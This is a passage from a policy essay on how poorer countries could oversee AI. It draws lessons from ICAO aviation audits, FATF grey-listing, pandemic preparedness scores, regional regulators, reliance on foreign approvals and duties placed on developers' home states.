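Kenya is the network's first and only African member. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reports that Philip Thigo, the president's technology envoy, represented the country at the first meeting. Membership gives Kenyan officials early access to methods that others pay to develop. But a Kenyan regulator would need staff who can run the tests on the loan and health apps that Kenyans use, and an envoy can't provide them. Training may come from a UN-supported network for building AI capacity, which started in July 2026 with a Kenyan university, JKUAT, among its founding members. Kenya already has one of Africa's most active data protection authorities, so international help may be reaching a country that is better prepared than most.

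China is building a separate institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to set it up in Shanghai in July 2026, and Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. If two groups of states develop different standards, a poor country may end up with two sets of commitments and the same few officials to carry them out.

### Treaties that researchers have proposed

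Researchers have proposed stricter agreements, none of which is in force. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as models because they combine binding duties with technical inspections and an international body. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that governments avoid strict rules for fear of falling behind a rival, and that they could adopt stricter ones if they could check that the rival was being careful too.

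*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building much of the checking into AI chips. States able to produce these chips would agree to add verification features to a significant share of the chips in their data centres, and would use them to prove that they were following common norms. In this version, the chips would not enforce the norms. A state that cheated would expect the others to retaliate, probably by no longer complying themselves. A state without chip factories would have to do almost nothing, which suits one with weak enforcement, but it would also have little say over the norms.

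AI treaties would probably copy the nuclear regime's division of work, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies what states report and the states regulate their own power plants. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) traces the agency's strength to physical evidence, since its inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material. AI inspectors could similarly count data centres and chips, but not copies of a downloaded model. The IAEA depends on the UN Security Council to act against a violator, and a permanent member can veto action against an ally. The same paper finds that uneven enforcement makes the agency look less neutral.

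*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has the clearest proposal for helping weaker states. It calls short-term support unsustainable for the least developed regions and proposes long-term assistance with training and regulation. It also proposes reviewing whether states keep their commitments and making violations count against their international reputation. Reputational penalties are easy to impose, but the older regimes for aviation and money laundering suggest that states respond more reliably when a bad review also costs them money.

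### Aviation audits

Airlines fly to countries that cannot supervise them, so passengers everywhere depend on the regulator in the airline's home state. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes the safety standards, and since 1999 it has audited how well each state applies them. Its auditors put several hundred questions to a state's aviation authority and ask for proof. The score is

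effective implementation = satisfactory answers / questions that apply × 100

so a state that answers 490 of 700 questions satisfactorily scores 70.

The questions cover eight elements of a working system. Five concern what a state has set up: its basic aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority, qualified technical staff and technical guidance. The other three concern how the authority licenses airlines and personnel, keeps them under surveillance and gets problems fixed. A state can therefore have an excellent law but a poor score for surveillance, and the public can see both. Qualified staff has long had one of the lowest average scores worldwide, and it is also the first thing an AI regulator in a poorer country would lack.

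ICAO can publish a warning about a serious danger, but it cannot fine anyone. Governments with large markets impose the penalties. After a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York in 1990, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to assess foreign aviation authorities against the ICAO standards. If an authority fails, its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. The EU goes further and bans airlines, sometimes every airline that a state has certified. In 2025 its list of banned airlines had about 170 entries, most of them there because their home states supervised them poorly.

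The threat of a downgrade can persuade a finance ministry to fund safety inspectors. When the FAA downgraded India's aviation safety rating in January 2014, the Indian cabinet had just approved 75 new posts for flight inspectors, and the country regained its rating in April 2015. Kenya obtained the top rating in 2017, and Kenya Airways began flying to New York in 2018. A minister who leaves an AI office empty faces no comparable penalty from abroad. It is hard to estimate how many accidents the audits have prevented, because aircraft and pilot training improved over the same years.

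The burden falls mainly on poorer states, and the EU and the FAA don't always agree with ICAO. ICAO withdrew its warning about Nepal in 2017, and Nepal scored about 70 after an audit in 2022, close to the world average. In 2025 the EU still banned every Nepalese airline, partly because one authority both regulates aviation and runs the airports. That objection has merit, and it would apply equally to Vietnam's science ministry, which both promotes and polices the AI industry. Still, a Nepalese official who has met ICAO's demands may reasonably ask whose standard counts. ICAO lifted its warning about Thailand after about two years, but the FAA took more than nine to restore the country's rating.

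Tanzania's regulators, like Kenya's, vary widely in quality. The EU banned all Tanzanian airlines in June 2025, although Tanzania's medicines regulator has reached WHO maturity level 3.

Aviation has two advantages that AI lacks. A country can refuse to let an aircraft land, whereas a chatbot can reach users there without prior approval. American and European passengers also fly on these airlines, so their governments have their own reason to care about supervision in Nepal. Few European voters have a personal interest in how well Ghana supervises a loan app. The aviation model would work best for computing sites, because states that make or sell AI chips could refuse to supply countries that fail an audit, and those states would share the danger if the chips were misused.

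### Money laundering and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. About 40 members and several regional bodies apply them to more than 200 countries and territories. The system relies on peer evaluation, in which experts from other governments study a country's laws, spend about two weeks there and publish a report.

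Since 2013, evaluators have rated countries against the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) standards in two ways. For technical compliance, they rate a country's laws and powers against each of the 40 recommendations. For effectiveness, they rate 11 outcomes, such as whether investigators prosecute money launderers and whether criminals can hide behind companies. Many countries do well on the first and badly on the second. The FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76 per cent of assessed countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 per cent in 2012. About half had the laws needed to identify a company's real owners, and 9 per cent met the effectiveness standard in this area.

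AI indices mostly lack this second set of marks. An AI index may give a country credit for having a regulator, while an FATF-style evaluation would assess how many systems the regulator had examined and what happened next.

Governments take the marks seriously because a poor result can put them on the FATF's "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. Banks read the list and may charge more or ask for more documents, so the FATF can put pressure on governments without fining them. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries were more likely to pass adequate laws against terrorist financing, and traced much of the effect to pressure from banks and investors.

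Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, compared emerging and developing countries and estimated that gray-listing reduced the money flowing in from abroad by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average, or $7.6 billion for an economy of $100 billion. The estimate may be too high, because listed countries often have other problems that put investors off, although Kida and Paetzold tried to control for these. Even a fraction of that loss would be many times larger than any AI regulator's budget. Nigeria and South Africa were on the list from February 2023 to October 2025, and Kenya was added in February 2024.

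International financial rules have also harmed ordinary people. Banks have closed the accounts of money-transfer companies rather than check each one, which makes it harder for migrants to send money home. Governments have also used the rules against their critics. Shortly before Uganda's election in January 2021, the authorities froze the accounts of two groups that represent non-governmental organisations and accused them of financing terrorism. Bangladesh similarly abused its Digital Security Act to arrest people, but Uganda's government could cite an international standard. An AI treaty that obliged states to monitor dangerous users could easily give governments an excuse to monitor journalists.

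*Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (Sharman, 2008) argues that developing states adopted anti-money-laundering policies because of blacklisting, imitation and competition for investment, not because the policies suited them. This fits what Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock call isomorphic mimicry. Passing the laws is the quickest way off a blacklist, so the share of countries with good laws can double while money laundering continues much as before.

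Rich states don't always enforce the rules better. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms in over 180 countries that set up companies for clients, asking for companies whose real owner nobody could trace. Nearly half of the replies didn't ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, and firms in poorer countries did about as well as those in rich ones. Low income evidently doesn't prevent a country from enforcing a rule that a clerk can apply by asking for a passport. The United States got the lowest possible mark on company ownership in its 2016 evaluation but has never been on the grey list.

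The FATF has responded to some of this criticism. Since late 2024 it has focused its listing reviews on high-income countries and those with large financial sectors, and it normally leaves out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk. This could weaken the regime if launderers move to the countries left out, but it spares states that could not have complied.

### High scores and poor results

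Countries had also been scored on pandemic preparedness before 2020, and COVID-19 tested those scores. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), a *Lancet* study of 177 countries, compared infection and death rates up to September 2021 with 12 measures of preparedness. These included the Global Health Security Index, which had ranked the United States first, and scores from evaluations that outside experts carried out with WHO. After adjusting for factors such as population age, altitude and season, the study found no meaningful link between the preparedness scores and infection or death rates.

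Infection rates were lower where people trusted the government and one another more, and where government was less corrupt. Assuming that trust caused the difference, the researchers estimated that global infections would have been 12.9 per cent lower if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40.3 per cent lower if every country had at least its level of trust between people. The margins of error were wide, at 5.7 to 17.8 per cent and 24.3 to 51.4 per cent respectively.

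The assumption is strong, because trusting societies differ from others in many ways, and poor countries missed a large share of their infections, which makes the comparison harder. Still, the result is a warning to anyone who plans to score states on their AI governance. The preparedness scores mostly counted plans, laboratories and legal powers, which did not show whether people would stay at home when officials asked them to.

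The result may not fully apply to AI safety. During the pandemic, millions of people had to follow advice, so enforcement depended partly on their trust. Regulators can catch a developer that skips a safety test without the public's cooperation. Trust matters more in policing misuse, which every state has to do, because regulators rely on people to report scams and heed warnings. If so, a government that people distrust would find even a well-designed AI treaty harder to apply at home, and signing the treaty would not make people trust it.

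### Regional regulators

Neighbouring states can share one regulator, as six small Caribbean states do in aviation, where a single authority handles licences and inspections. A team of 20 AI specialists at $100,000 each would cost $2 million a year, more than all the money Rwanda had found for its AI policy by 2023. Six countries could split that for about $333,000 each. A joint market also gives companies more reason to stay and comply than a country with a few million internet users does.

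Sharing a regulator has drawbacks. When the FAA downgraded the Caribbean authority in 2020, it downgraded all six member states at once. Governments are also slow to hand over powers, as the unfinished ratification of the African Medicines Agency shows. And a person with a complaint may live far from the regional office and speak a different language from its staff.

A regional regulator might earn trust where people suspect that national officials protect their friends, since one president can't as easily dismiss a commissioner who answers to six governments. In the conjoint experiment, people in Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international AI rules to national ones. The regional regulator would take over auditing models, the work national regulators are least able to do. Complaints could stay with a national office, such as the data protection authority, which people would deal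 with and judge.

### Relying on another state's approval

A regulator with little money can accept a decision that a better-equipped one has made. Medicines regulators often do this, which avoids repeating expensive tests. A country might likewise allow a medical AI system that has passed the EU's checks and use its own staff to examine systems that nobody else has.

Approval in one place is weak evidence of performance in another. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", according to the United Nations panel. A European assessor would have no reason to test for that error. Companies can also change a model after approval, and the EU itself was late in putting its national enforcers in place.

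Majorities in Nigeria, Kenya and Indonesia trust the EU to regulate AI, so a label showing European approval might well reassure people there. That trust would be warranted only for what the Europeans tested, and few patients could tell what that was. Relying on European approval leaves the national regulator in place but may weaken it, if the finance ministry decides that the EU is doing the work for free. Reliance works better when the law gives the regulator a task of its own, such as testing approved systems in local languages.

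### Outside audit

Inspectors from other countries could examine each national AI regulator, as ICAO does for aviation and the FATF does for money laundering controls. Their reports would reach citizens without passing through the government's press office. A regulator could also use a bad score to argue for more staff, as India's aviation authority did. In the Bayesian example, a good report from inspectors with no stake in the result is strong evidence, because a weak regulator would find it hard to get one.

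Auditing national regulators costs money, and so does preparing for the audits. A dozen officials who spend six months collecting documents for an evaluation team can't examine loan apps during that time. If large markets penalize countries that score badly, the penalties fall on exporters and migrants who had no part in the regulator's failures. An audit of a Kenyan regulator would also look like a distraction if nobody audited the American one, whose failures could do far more harm.

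Audit leaves the national regulator in place and is the arrangement most likely to make public trust in that regulator match its performance. That may mean less trust at first. Indonesians who now trust their government to regulate AI would learn from an audit that its ethics council does not exist. If auditors publish only a total score, a government can raise it by passing new laws. Separate scores for laws and results would show the public that nothing else had changed.

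### Duties on developers' home states

The state where a developer has its headquarters can search its offices, question its staff and collect penalties through its courts. An international agreement could oblige that state to prevent its companies from causing harm abroad. International law on bribery already works this way. Under a 1997 convention of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, governments must make it a crime for their companies to bribe foreign officials. In 2009 the American company KBR pleaded guilty in a US court to a scheme to bribe Nigerian officials for gas contracts, and it and its former parent, Halliburton, agreed to pay $579 million. Nigeria settled its own case against Halliburton for $35 million the next year.

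The home state could impose a penalty that Nigeria couldn't have. The main drawback is that most of the money went to the US Treasury. Home states also want their companies to outcompete foreign rivals. In June 2026 the US government set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give it up to 30 days' access to a new model before release, and its order rules out mandatory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues note. The US would have to accept more than that under a treaty. India tested cough syrup for export because foreign buyers could go elsewhere, but poorer countries have few alternative suppliers of frontier AI.

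For the most capable models, enforcement by the developer's home state is still the only arrangement that gives the duty to a government with power over the developer, and it does not depend on weak regulators in other countries. But it does not build trust in those regulators, since a Ghanaian made safer by an inspection in San Francisco has no reason to credit anyone in Accra. She would also have no vote over the people who protect her and, unless the agreement provided for it, no right to complain to them. If home states had to accept foreign complaints forwarded by the complainant's own data protection authority, that authority would have a useful job and a public record of cases.
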